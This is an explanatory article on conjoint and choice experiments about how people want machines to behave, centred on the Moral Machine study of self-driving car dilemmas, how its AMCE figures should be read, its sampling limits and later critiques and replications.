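# Choice experiments on how the public wants AI systems to behave

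## What is a choice experiment about machine behaviour, and what do its numbers mean?

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between described alternatives, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature of an alternative counts. When the subject is machine behaviour, the alternatives are things a machine might do. Suppose that the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy riding in it die instead. The respondent sees both outcomes side by side and clicks on the one the car should choose. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put questions of this form to visitors to a website and collected about 40 million answers. Much of the literature calls self-driving cars autonomous vehicles (AVs).

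The experiments measure stated preferences, which researchers infer from answers to hypothetical questions, not from behaviour with real consequences. Asking respondents which of two alternatives is better is called a pairwise comparison.

A single answer to the question above is hard to interpret because people can give it for different reasons. Someone who wants the car to stay on course may want to protect the boy, think that a car owes its passengers special care, blame the pedestrians for ignoring the signal, or simply prefer that the car do nothing. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto describe the same problem in ordinary survey experiments in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). One prominent study of attitudes to immigration gave respondents a news story about either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant, changing only his face, name and country of origin. Respondents could still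 have inferred his religion, education or command of English from those cues, and the design cannot show which of these inferences affected their opinions.

A conjoint experiment deals with this by randomly varying several features of each alternative at once. An attribute is a feature that varies, such as age, and its levels are the values it can take, such as young and old. A profile is a complete description, with one level for every attribute. Because the experiment combines ages with group sizes and traffic signals at random, young and old profiles differ, on average, only in age. In the vehicle studies, some attributes are personal features of the people affected, such as age, sex or status, and others are structural features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger or whether the car has to swerve.

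Most of these experiments use a forced choice, in which the respondent cannot abstain, treat both sides equally or leave the outcome to chance. Hainmueller and colleagues used one in a study of imaginary presidential candidates, reasoning that voters also have to cast a single ballot. They also asked respondents to rate each candidate on a seven-point scale, which can show that a respondent likes both candidates or neither, while a forced choice cannot. A respondent who would rather leave the choice between a boy and three pensioners to chance still has to pick a side, and the analyst cannot distinguish that answer from anyone else's.

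### Where the method came from, and why researchers turned it on machines

The method is much older than its use in studying machine behaviour. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement in 1964, and in 1971 Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced conjoint analysis to marketing, where firms have since used it to measure consumers' preferences, forecast demand and develop products. In the 1970s, sociologists developed a similar tool, known as "vignettes" and "factorial surveys". Daniel McFadden's 1974 work gave economists a standard statistical model of choice. Political scientists took up the method later, and in 2014 Hainmueller and colleagues wrote that conjoint analysis was not yet widely used in their field.

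Choice experiments about machines involve a new kind of question, because a machine follows a rule that somebody set earlier, whereas a human driver reacts in the moment. Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree beforehand on how self-driving vehicles should resolve fatal dilemmas, even if these are rare. They add that engineers and ethicists cannot decide this alone, because citizens who reject the rule may refuse the vehicles.

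Economists often prefer observing people's choices to asking about them, but people have made few observable choices about how machines should behave. Carmakers do not sell a choice of crash rules, so no purchases show how much more a buyer would pay for one than another. Records of human driving also help little, because drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, as Awad and colleagues point out, and survivors may not have realised that they faced one.

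Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) made an early proposal to obtain moral exchange rates from the public, though it did not concern machines. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, they wanted society to agree, by a vote or something like it, on numbers such as how many bags of household waste do as much harm as burning a gallon of gasoline. Measurement can settle the number in a few cases, such as when the only harm on both sides is carbon dioxide. In most cases, they argued, there is probably no objectively right value, so society has to decide on one collectively. An agreed number would also prevent inefficiency. If one person saves gasoline and ignores trash while another does the reverse, both may prefer an outcome in which each makes the cut that is easy for them.

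Participants in this scheme state the exchange rate themselves, whereas participants in a choice experiment only choose, and the researcher infers the rate from their choices. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues later studied rules for combining the stated values. The 2015 proposal suggests breaking each activity down into attributes, such as the effects of gasoline on global warming and on energy dependence, but warns that whoever decides on the breakdown can have considerable influence over the result. This also applies to conjoint experiments, where the researcher chooses the attributes and no analysis can recover the weight of one that was left out.

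Even a short list of attributes produces more profiles than a study can test. The candidate study had eight attributes. Six had six levels each and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. Its 311 respondents judged 1,733 pairs. Almost every possible candidate appeared once or not at all, so the analyst has to pool information across profiles. The two standard ways of pooling produce numbers that mean different things.

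### The random-utility model

One approach starts from a model of the person who chooses. Suppose that every alternative has a utility for the respondent, a number that is higher the better the respondent likes it, and that this utility is a weighted sum of the attributes plus a random term:

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_L x_L + ε

The x's code the levels (1 for young, 0 for old), the β's are the weights the researcher wants to know, and ε is noise. The noise covers whatever the description leaves out and whatever varies between answers, such as attention, mood or a slip of the finger. The respondent picks the alternative with the higher U. If V is the weighted sum without the noise, the respondent picks A over B when V_A − V_B is larger than ε_B − ε_A, which happens with some probability between 0 and 1.

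The exact probability depends on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the model that statisticians call probit. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the logit formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

A change of notation turns this into the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each alternative a positive strength s = exp(V). Then

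P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The basic Bradley–Terry model gives each alternative its own strength, without using attributes. The logit model adds the assumption that an alternative's strength comes from its attributes, so it can predict choices between profiles that nobody has yet seen.

In a made-up example, "many people" has a weight of 1.5 against "few", and "young" has a weight of 0.8 against "old". If two groups differ only in size, the model predicts that respondents spare the larger one in 82 percent of cases. If they differ only in age, it predicts that respondents spare the young in 69 percent. If the choice is between a large old group and a small young one, the difference in V is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the model predicts that respondents spare the large old group in 67 percent of cases. In practice, the analyst starts with the choices people made and finds the weights that make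 those choices most probable.

The weights have no natural unit. If every weight and the size of the noise doubled, no probability would change, so we can estimate the weights only relative to the noise. A group of respondents with small weights may care little about the attributes, or it may have answered carelessly. The ratio of two weights is safer to interpret. In the example, the weight on youth is a little over half the weight on the step from few people to many.

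Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) use a similar model in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare policies for allocating scarce critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each policy was a list of numbers on efficiency and fairness. The researchers assumed that a participant's utility is linear in those numbers and that inconsistent answers come from normally distributed shocks. Participants could also say they were indifferent, so this was not a forced choice. Each participant answered one set of comparisons drawn at random and another selected by an algorithm. The algorithm used the participant's earlier answers to choose each new comparison, aiming to recommend a policy that would serve the participant well even under the least favourable weights those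 answers still allowed.

All of this depends on the model being roughly right. The logit formula implies, and experiments can test, that if A beats B by odds of two to one and B beats C by three to one, A beats C by six to one. The simple version also assumes that youth adds the same utility whether the group is large or small, and that one set of weights fits everybody. Hainmueller and colleagues grant that such models can use data efficiently, but object that the results are valid only if people actually behave as assumed. People may not add up weights at all. Some settle for the first option that seems good enough. Others decide lexicographically, meaning they look at the attribute that matters most to them and consider another only to break a tie.

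### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues therefore proposed a quantity that requires no theory of how people reach their decisions. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the average change in the probability that an alternative is chosen when that attribute changes level, taken over all values of the other attributes. To find the AMCE of "young" as against "old", imagine the following calculation. Take a young group with some particular set of other features and a particular opposing group, and find the probability that respondents spare it. Make the group old, leave everything else alone, and find the probability again. The difference is the effect of youth in that one match-up. Repeat this for every combination of other features and opponents, and average the differences, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs:

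AMCE = Σ [ P(spared | young, r, o) − P(spared | old, r, o) ] × p(r, o)

Here r stands for the group's remaining features, o for the opposing group's full profile, and p(r, o) for how often the two occur together.

Nobody can do this calculation directly, because no respondent sees every match-up. But if the computer randomises age independently of everything else, the analyst can get an unbiased estimate of the AMCE by subtracting the share of old profiles that respondents chose from the share of young profiles that they chose. A linear regression of the choices on an indicator for "young" gives the same number. Choosing one profile in a pair means rejecting the other, and a single person's answers tend to resemble one another, so Hainmueller and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for correlation within each respondent.

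The shortcut depends on three assumptions.

- *Stability and no carryover.* A respondent would give the same answer to a question wherever it came in the series and whatever came before it. This fails if, say, someone who has just sacrificed a child makes up for it on the next screen. Researchers can check by comparing answers to the opening question with answers to later ones.
- *No order effects within a pair.* Swapping left and right leaves the choice unchanged. The check is to estimate the effects separately by position.
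- *Randomisation.* The draw of profiles has nothing to do with how respondents would choose, and every combination under study has some chance of appearing. A proper random draw guarantees this, though a small sample can still come out lopsided.

Researchers sometimes rule out absurd combinations of attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues, for example, excluded research scientists without a college education from the profiles in their study of immigration. The attribute of interest, such as age, then no longer varies independently of the others, so the analyst has to compare similar profiles within each permitted stratum and average the results.

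The AMCE became the usual measure in this field partly through the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues report that the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Johnston and colleagues note that the study assumed no functional form for people's utilities. However, Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021) observe in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments* that the standard approach has important limitations for studying how respondents differ from one another. An average can hide a split among respondents, which can be politically awkward.

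### A positive effect without a majority

A hypothetical conjoint experiment has two attributes, age (young or old) and number (many or few), and the computer draws each level independently and with equal probability. Of 100 respondents, 60 look first at number. They spare the larger group, and if the groups are equally large they spare the old. The other 40 look first at age and spare the young, using number only to break ties. The table covers the pairs in which one group is young and the other old.

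| Pair | Share of such pairs | The 60 spare | The 40 spare | Support for the young side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | the old | the young | 40% |
| Many young, few old | 25% | the young | the young | 100% |
| Few young, many old | 25% | the old | the young | 40% |

For the 60, age matters only when the numbers are equal, which happens half the time. In those cases a change from old to young lowers a group's chance of being spared by 0.5 on average, because it turns a win into a draw against a young opponent and a draw into a loss against an old one. (A draw is a pair of identical profiles, where either side is as likely to win.) Averaged over all cases, their effect is −0.25. For the 40, age matters every time and the effect is +0.5. The AMCE of "young" is therefore

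0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.05

Respondents spare 52.5 percent of the young profiles and 47.5 percent of the old ones, even though 60 of the 100 people favour the old when all else is equal. The shares therefore don't show that most people prefer to save the young. Young profiles are spared more often because the 40 people who favour them always put age first, while the other 60 use age only to break ties. A logit model with one set of weights for everyone is also misleading. Fitted to these choices, it gives "young" a weight of about +0.3 and "many" a weight of about 2.2, and it predicts that 57 percent of people would spare the young when both groups are the same size, but only 40 percent would.

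The sign of the effect also depends on the mix of cases. If nine groups in ten are large, two groups match in size 82 percent of the time, so age breaks many more ties. The AMCE of "young" then falls to 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.82, or about −0.05, even though no respondent has changed their mind. Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge this about their measure. They suggest giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise, and they warn that a researcher could pick weights that push the effect in a desired direction.

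Political scientists have argued at length about what can be concluded from an AMCE. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often read conjoint results as statements about majorities. They show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, and derive bounds on the share of respondents who prefer a given feature. Such bounds are easy to derive for the two-attribute example. Anyone who ranks the four profiles consistently, and who favours the same age in large groups and in small ones, has a personal effect of either 0.25 or 0.5, towards the young or the old. An average of +0.05 is then compatible with anything from 40 to 73 percent of people favouring the young. Adding attributes widens the range, because a preference that only breaks ties can then have an effect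 close to zero.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion. They argue that what matters in an election is how a feature changes a candidate's share of the vote, and that the AMCE measures this for elections whose voters and candidates resemble those in the experiment. On this view, weak preferences should count for little. Most voters might favour a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would hardly ever decide a vote, so its AMCE would be near zero. They also warn against reading an AMCE as the proportion of people who prefer a feature, or as the change in a candidate's probability of winning.

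The reply is persuasive for elections but less so for machines. A designer considering the rule "if all else is equal, spare the young" needs to know how people choose when all else is equal, and in the example people reject the rule by 60 to 40. The AMCE instead measures how much youth shifts support for an outcome across a mix of situations. The experiment's mix should therefore resemble the real one, but Awad and colleagues concede that even the frequency of fatal dilemmas on the road is extremely hard to estimate.

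Analysts of a large conjoint experiment also cannot simply pick out the pairs in which all else is equal, because such pairs are too rare. In the candidate study, two candidates would match on every attribute other than religion about once in 31,104 draws. To learn the majority's view on a single feature, it is better to ask about it directly, with the other features held fixed.

### Describing opinion and setting a rule

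Researchers use the results in two ways. The first is to describe public opinion. Awad and colleagues present their findings mainly as this kind of description. They argue that policymakers should know what people expect of autonomous vehicles, because those expectations will affect whether people are willing to buy the vehicles and tolerate them on the road, but that the public's preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". A study that describes public opinion needs a sample that resembles the population it describes, and it must state clearly which profiles the respondents saw.

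The other use is to set the rule that a machine will follow. Participatory elicitation means asking the people affected by a system for their preferences so that designers can build these into it. Johnston and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers encoded participants' answers in an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients. To choose between two patients, such an algorithm needs a score for each of them, not just an average effect. A random-utility model provides a score for every possible profile, including those no respondent saw. The designer also needs a method of aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one ranking or decision rule, because the 60 respondents in the example and the other 40 would write different rules.

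## What did the Moral Machine ask, and what did its players choose?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine website to the public on 23 June 2016. It was in English at first and in ten languages by March 2017. Awad and colleagues analysed the 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made by 20 December 2017.

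The researchers describe the site as a "serious game". Each session had 13 dilemmas. Players then saw which characters they had spared and sacrificed most often, and how their priorities compared with other players'. They could share this summary on social media. Because the site went viral, the sample was far larger than any survey firm could have recruited, but it was also self-selected.

### The dilemmas

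In every dilemma the car will kill one of two groups of one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Players see the outcomes as pictures and can click a button to read a written description.

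Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session each test one comparison between characters, with two dilemmas each on humans against pets, larger against smaller groups, age, sex, fitness and social status. Awad and colleagues wrote the rules so that the groups often match in other respects. In a dilemma about sex, a female athlete is paired with a male athlete and a girl with a boy. In one about age, each character is paired with an older or younger one of the same sex, so a grown woman counts as young against an elderly woman and as old against a girl. In one about number, the larger group has the same kinds of characters as the smaller one, plus one to four extra. These rules allow 1,421,927 different line-ups.

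Three features of the situation also vary at random. Either group may die if the car stays on course (two possibilities). Both groups may be pedestrians, or either one may be in the car (three possibilities). The crossing may have no signals, or signals may show that a given group is crossing legally or illegally (three possibilities). Multiplying the line-ups by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, often rounded to "26 million" in the literature. The thirteenth dilemma of a session is entirely random and can put any characters in any numbers on either side. A player hardly ever meets the same dilemma twice, so the data cannot show whether people would repeat their answers.

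Because the Moral Machine's age dilemmas always match the two groups in size and sex, the AMCE for age comes closer to what players want when all else about the victims is equal than it would in a fully randomised design. The drawback of matching is that 12 of the 13 dilemmas give hardly any information about exchange rates between features, such as how many elderly people a player would let die to save one child. To estimate those rates, an analyst has to use the random dilemma or assume a model.

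### From clicks to effects

Each dilemma gave the researchers two observations, one for each group, recording whether the player spared it. They used linear regression on these observations to estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute.

Pedestrians sometimes jaywalk but passengers cannot, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would mix the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of breaking the law. The researchers therefore estimated the preference for pedestrians only from dilemmas without signals, and the preference for the lawful only from dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crosses legally and the other illegally. For status, they compared only executives and homeless people, leaving out doctors, criminals and pregnant women.

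Dilemmas without signals were also more common than those with a legal crossing or those with an illegal one. For the remaining attributes, the researchers corrected this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability of its signal setting. For example, if half the dilemmas had no signals, a quarter showed a legal crossing and a quarter an illegal one, each answer to a dilemma without signals would get a weight of 2 and every other answer a weight of 4. The three settings would then count equally.

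The ranking of the attributes also depends on which groups the dilemmas compared. For most of the project, the young always faced the old and women always faced men. The team later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as women against women, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that including them, with equal weight, would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status. When both groups are young, one young group survives and another dies whatever the player does, so these dilemmas move the survival rates of young and old towards 50 percent. An age effect of 0.49 would fall to about 0.25. The effects of lawfulness, of being a passenger and of inaction would rise, because nothing else distinguishes the groups in these dilemmas. Lawfulness would then probably outrank youth, even though the players' views had not changed.

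Checks supported the usual assumptions. The effects had the same direction and similar sizes at all 13 positions in a session and on both sides of the screen. Players who opened the written descriptions showed larger effects than those who relied on the pictures, so unclear drawings may have made the published effects slightly too small. Because players might change their behaviour after seeing their summary, the researchers repeated the analysis using only each player's first completed session. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same.

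### The preferences

The table lists the nine preferences, strongest first. The last column gives the approximate range of each effect across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, read from the axes of Awad and colleagues' charts.

| Preference | Comparison behind the estimate | Rough range across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Equal numbers of humans and pets | 0.3 to 0.7 |
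| More lives over fewer | A group, and the same kinds of characters plus extra ones | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Young over old | Younger and older characters of the same sex | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lawful over unlawful | Pedestrians crossing legally and illegally | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher over lower status | Executives and homeless people | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit | Fitter and less fit characters of the same sex | 0.05 to 0.25 |
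| Women over men | Female and male characters of the same type | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Dilemmas without signals | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course over swerving | All the dilemmas in the main analysis | 0 to 0.09 |

Worldwide, the effect for age is 0.49. Each age dilemma has a younger group and an older one, so the two survival rates add up to 100 percent. This means players spared the younger group in about 75 percent of answers and the older group in about 25 percent. For inaction the effect is 0.06, so players let the car stay on course in 53 percent of answers and made it swerve in 47 percent. Because these percentages count answers, they don't show what share of people held each preference.

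Awad and colleagues call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers must consider. These preferences are not equally easy to turn into policy, since German guidelines from 2017 put human life before animal life but prohibit distinctions by age. The preferences about status, fitness and sex are weaker but still clear, though they also come from forced choices.

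The random dilemmas allowed the team to compare individual characters. When a character stood alone on one side, the team calculated how much its chance of being spared differed from that of an ordinary adult in the same position. A girl's chance was 0.15 higher and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Players were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog.

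The 0.15 for a girl and the 0.49 for age are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of dilemma. The groups in an age dilemma are the same size, but in a random dilemma a lone girl may face up to five others, and players who care strongly about saving more lives will often sacrifice her whatever her age.

Players' personal characteristics made little difference. The team included age, sex, education, income, politics and religion in one regression for each attribute, and every effect was below 0.1. None of these characteristics split players into groups with opposite average preferences. For example, men and women both tended to spare female characters, though women did so more strongly. This is good evidence that the main results don't come from one demographic group, but weaker evidence that individuals agree, since a group's average can hide a split within it.

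### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects for each of the 130 countries. They then standardised each effect by expressing it as the number of standard deviations from the average country. A clustering algorithm started with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the pair of clusters that least increased the variation within clusters. Near the end of this process, three large clusters remained.

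- *Western.* North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. The Scandinavian countries form a subgroup.
- *Eastern.* Far Eastern countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- *Southern.* Latin America, together with France and a number of territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets than players elsewhere. The weak preference for pedestrians and the moderate preference for the lawful vary little between clusters.

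The labels describe the clusters only loosely. When the researchers cut the same tree into nine clusters, one grouped Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States and Britain, and another grouped Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia with France. They compared these clusters with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on surveys of values. About 59 percent of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. That is far more than under random assignment in 1,000 trials, but about four in ten countries still did not match.

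Standardising also makes small differences look large. National effects for inaction vary by less than 0.1 and those for sparing humans by about 0.4, yet both attributes influence the clusters equally. This matters most for countries with few players, the smallest of which has 101 in the analysis. If each of them played one session, the country's age effect rests on 202 dilemmas and has a sampling error of about ±0.12. The age effects of all 130 countries lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so an error of that size could move a country from one end of the range to the other. For inaction, the error would be about ±0.05, more than half the range of all countries. The largest national sample has 448,125 people, so chance barely affects its results.

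### Links with culture and institutions

Several national preferences correlate with features of the countries. Awad and colleagues report rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 an identical ranking.

Players in individualistic countries spared the larger group more consistently (a correlation of 0.5 across 87 countries) and also favoured the young more. Awad and colleagues connect the second result with collectivistic cultures' respect for older people. In countries with a stronger rule of law, players more strongly favoured pedestrians who crossed legally (a correlation of 0.3 across 122 countries). They report that the effect is modest, with a rise of one standard deviation in the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing those who crossed legally. Players in countries with more economic inequality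 treated executives and homeless people more unequally. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects of health and survival.

The researchers also measured how far each country's nine preferences were from those of the United States, and compared this with the country's cultural distance from the United States according to the World Values Survey. Countries that were culturally more distant tended to have more distant preferences, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how far preferences were from those of the United States.

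### Who the players were

Only some players answered the optional demographic survey, which appeared four months after the launch. The analysis of individual differences used data from 492,921 players. The project has some demographic information for a wider group of about 586,000 people, 27 percent of whom were women. Most of those who answered were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Players who skipped the survey made similar choices to those who took it.

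For the United States, Awad and colleagues checked how much this imbalance matters. They compared their American survey-takers with the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and found too many men and too many young people. They then used a method called post-stratification. They divided both samples into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each player by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the players. If young male graduates on middle incomes made up 12 percent of players and 3 percent of the population, each would have a weight of one quarter. The researchers dropped the 20 cells that had no players, which represent less than 4 percent of the population.

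Reweighting changed little. Eight of the nine effects kept their direction and order, and the five strongest barely changed. The exception was the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest effect. So the shortage of women and older people does not explain the main results for Americans. But the method assumes that players resemble non-players in the same cell, which the team acknowledges is a strong assumption. A retired woman who plays an online game about self-driving cars may differ from other retired women in ways the census does not record, such as her interest in technology. The team did not repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries.

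Another difficulty is that countries with many visitors to the site, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, dominate the worldwide figures. Giving every country equal weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting countries by population would let a few very large ones decide the result. Awad and colleagues consider each option open to criticism and treat their players as representative of a "population of interest", the technically minded people who are likely to buy self-driving cars first. That describes the sample reasonably well, but this population excludes most of the pedestrians whom those cars will meet.

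The Moral Machine team defends the data mainly by pointing out that the national results agree with what other sources show about culture and institutions. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the answers evidently contain real information about the places they come from. But correlations between countries depend on how the countries differ, not on the overall level. If young, educated men everywhere favour the young by 0.1 more than their compatriots do, every national figure would be 0.1 too high and every correlation would be the same. The defence therefore supports statements such as "players in Japan favour the young less than players in France" much better than it supports the figure of 0.49.

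Selection can also create a correlation if it works differently from country to country. The link between inequality and status may be an example. Awad and colleagues note that high-status people are probably over-represented among the players, especially in countries with high income inequality. If well-off players favour executives, an unequal country will appear to favour them even if its citizens as a whole do not. Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

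The dilemmas had limits that a better sample would not remove. Players knew for certain who each character was and who would die. A real car might detect a child with 70 percent confidence and face a collision more likely to injure than to kill. Awad and colleagues call their assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also left out relationships between the player and the victims, such as marriage or kinship, because their earlier work had found no strong effect.

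### A second study on the same website

The site also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three, from countries with at least 200 such players. In each version, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a man can save them by an action that kills one other person. In Switch, he diverts the car to a side track where one person stands. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the car stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, he pushes a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

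On average across countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably, especially among Asian countries. Many Labs 2, an independent international replication project, also found Switch significantly more acceptable than Loop in 11 of 19 countries, and most of the exceptions had small samples.

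To explain why acceptance of the sacrifice varied between countries, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, lost friends are hard to replace, and earlier studies had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Acceptance was higher in countries with higher relational mobility, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. The correlations among Asian countries were 0.83 to 0.95, but the published significance levels imply that these are based on only six countries.

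The trolley study has the same selection problem as the main experiment. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who answered its demographic survey, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32 and 73 percent had a college education. They also leaned left and were not very religious. The paper acknowledges that this may be one reason so many participants accepted pushing someone off a bridge. The results strengthen the case that a website can be used to find a common order of preferences even when its users are unrepresentative, but they give less reason to trust the percentages.

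### Replications and new uses of the data

Researchers have put similar questions to more balanced samples. *Life and death decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. Some participants answered a simplified replication of the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to have the car treat people equally, and many did. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), which used dilemmas about age, status and sex, found that most participants preferred an impartial rule when offered one. These findings suggest that the wording of the question matters at least as much as the make-up of the sample.

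Other researchers have reused the original material for new purposes. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, researchers showed participants in a laboratory the original pictures, asked for a gut decision and then displayed what an AI had supposedly decided. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 language models the same kind of dilemma and compared their answers with human preferences.

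Two works from 2026 treat the national results as a summary of what each country wants. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to each country's answers, which gives the country 24 weights, one for each moral feature. The weights also cover trade-offs that the matched dilemmas leave out. In its experiments, each of 137 countries acts as a single voter. To be included, a country needs at least 1,000 complete dilemmas, which fewer than 80 players can supply in one session each. Its model must also predict at least half of the answers used to fit it, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

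*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the national AMCEs as a benchmark for robots controlled by a language model. On each attribute it assigns 0 to the country with the weakest preference and 1 to the country with the strongest. A country that scores 0 for sparing the young still favours them, since even the weakest national effect is around 0.4, or 70 answers in 100 in favour of the young. For inaction, national effects differ by less than 0.1, but the scale stretches that difference to the same 0-to-1 range as every other attribute. Where the country at either end had only a hundred or so players, chance may have determined the scale for all the other countries.

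## Do people want machines to weigh age, sex or status at all?

The Moral Machine asked forced-choice questions, so a player who thought that cars should ignore sex had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that such questions let players choose only whom to favor, not whether to favor anyone. They use race, which the Moral Machine left out, as an example. If players had had to choose between black and white people, their combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road. They think the same caution applies to the results on sex, age and status.

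### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray's first study, from April 2019, asked people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. Each question dealt with one feature, and together they covered all the Moral Machine's comparisons except humans against pets. On age, for example, one group could say that cars should kill elderly people to save children, or the reverse. A second group could also say that cars should treat the lives of both equally. About 3,000 people took part and were randomly assigned to the groups. The researchers excluded the 647 who failed at least one of three attention checks, which left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

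Among people who had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7 percent said that cars should save women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same views. If 97.9 percent of the forced group would also have chosen equal treatment, then nearly all of its answers about sex were second choices, and at least 85.6 percent of the group picked women despite preferring equal treatment.

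Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. On age, 77.3 percent chose equal treatment, according to figures that Paulo and colleagues quote.

People might have picked the third answer only because it did not mention killing and so sounded kinder. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans from an online panel. This time, the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. Lawfulness concerns what people did, so respondents may feel that someone who crosses against the signal has accepted part of the risk.

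In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on structural features, and the other also used personal features. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent of participants. This is good evidence against the Moral Machine preferences taken together, but it shows little about any single feature. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by the idea of sparing the rich would also have had to reject the second car.

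### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They accept that how preferences are measured can affect the result, and that their players could not say outright that a car should ignore a feature. They think each method is useful, because eight separate questions let people state a principle and the Moral Machine shows how much a feature counts when it competes with others.

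They also argue that players could express a wish for equality indirectly. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so a player who thought cars should ignore age could choose by the other features alone. If millions of players had done this, the age effect would have disappeared and age would have ranked last of the nine attributes.

This argument shows that many players took age into account, but not that most did. Suppose a share q of the answers came from players who ignored age. Those answers have an average effect of zero, and the rest can have an effect of at most 1, which would mean sparing the young every time. The overall effect then cannot exceed 1 − q. The measured effect was 0.49, so q could be as high as 0.51, or about half of the answers. For sex, the effect was about 0.3 in the countries where it was largest, so even there about 70 percent of the answers could have come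 from players who ignored sex.

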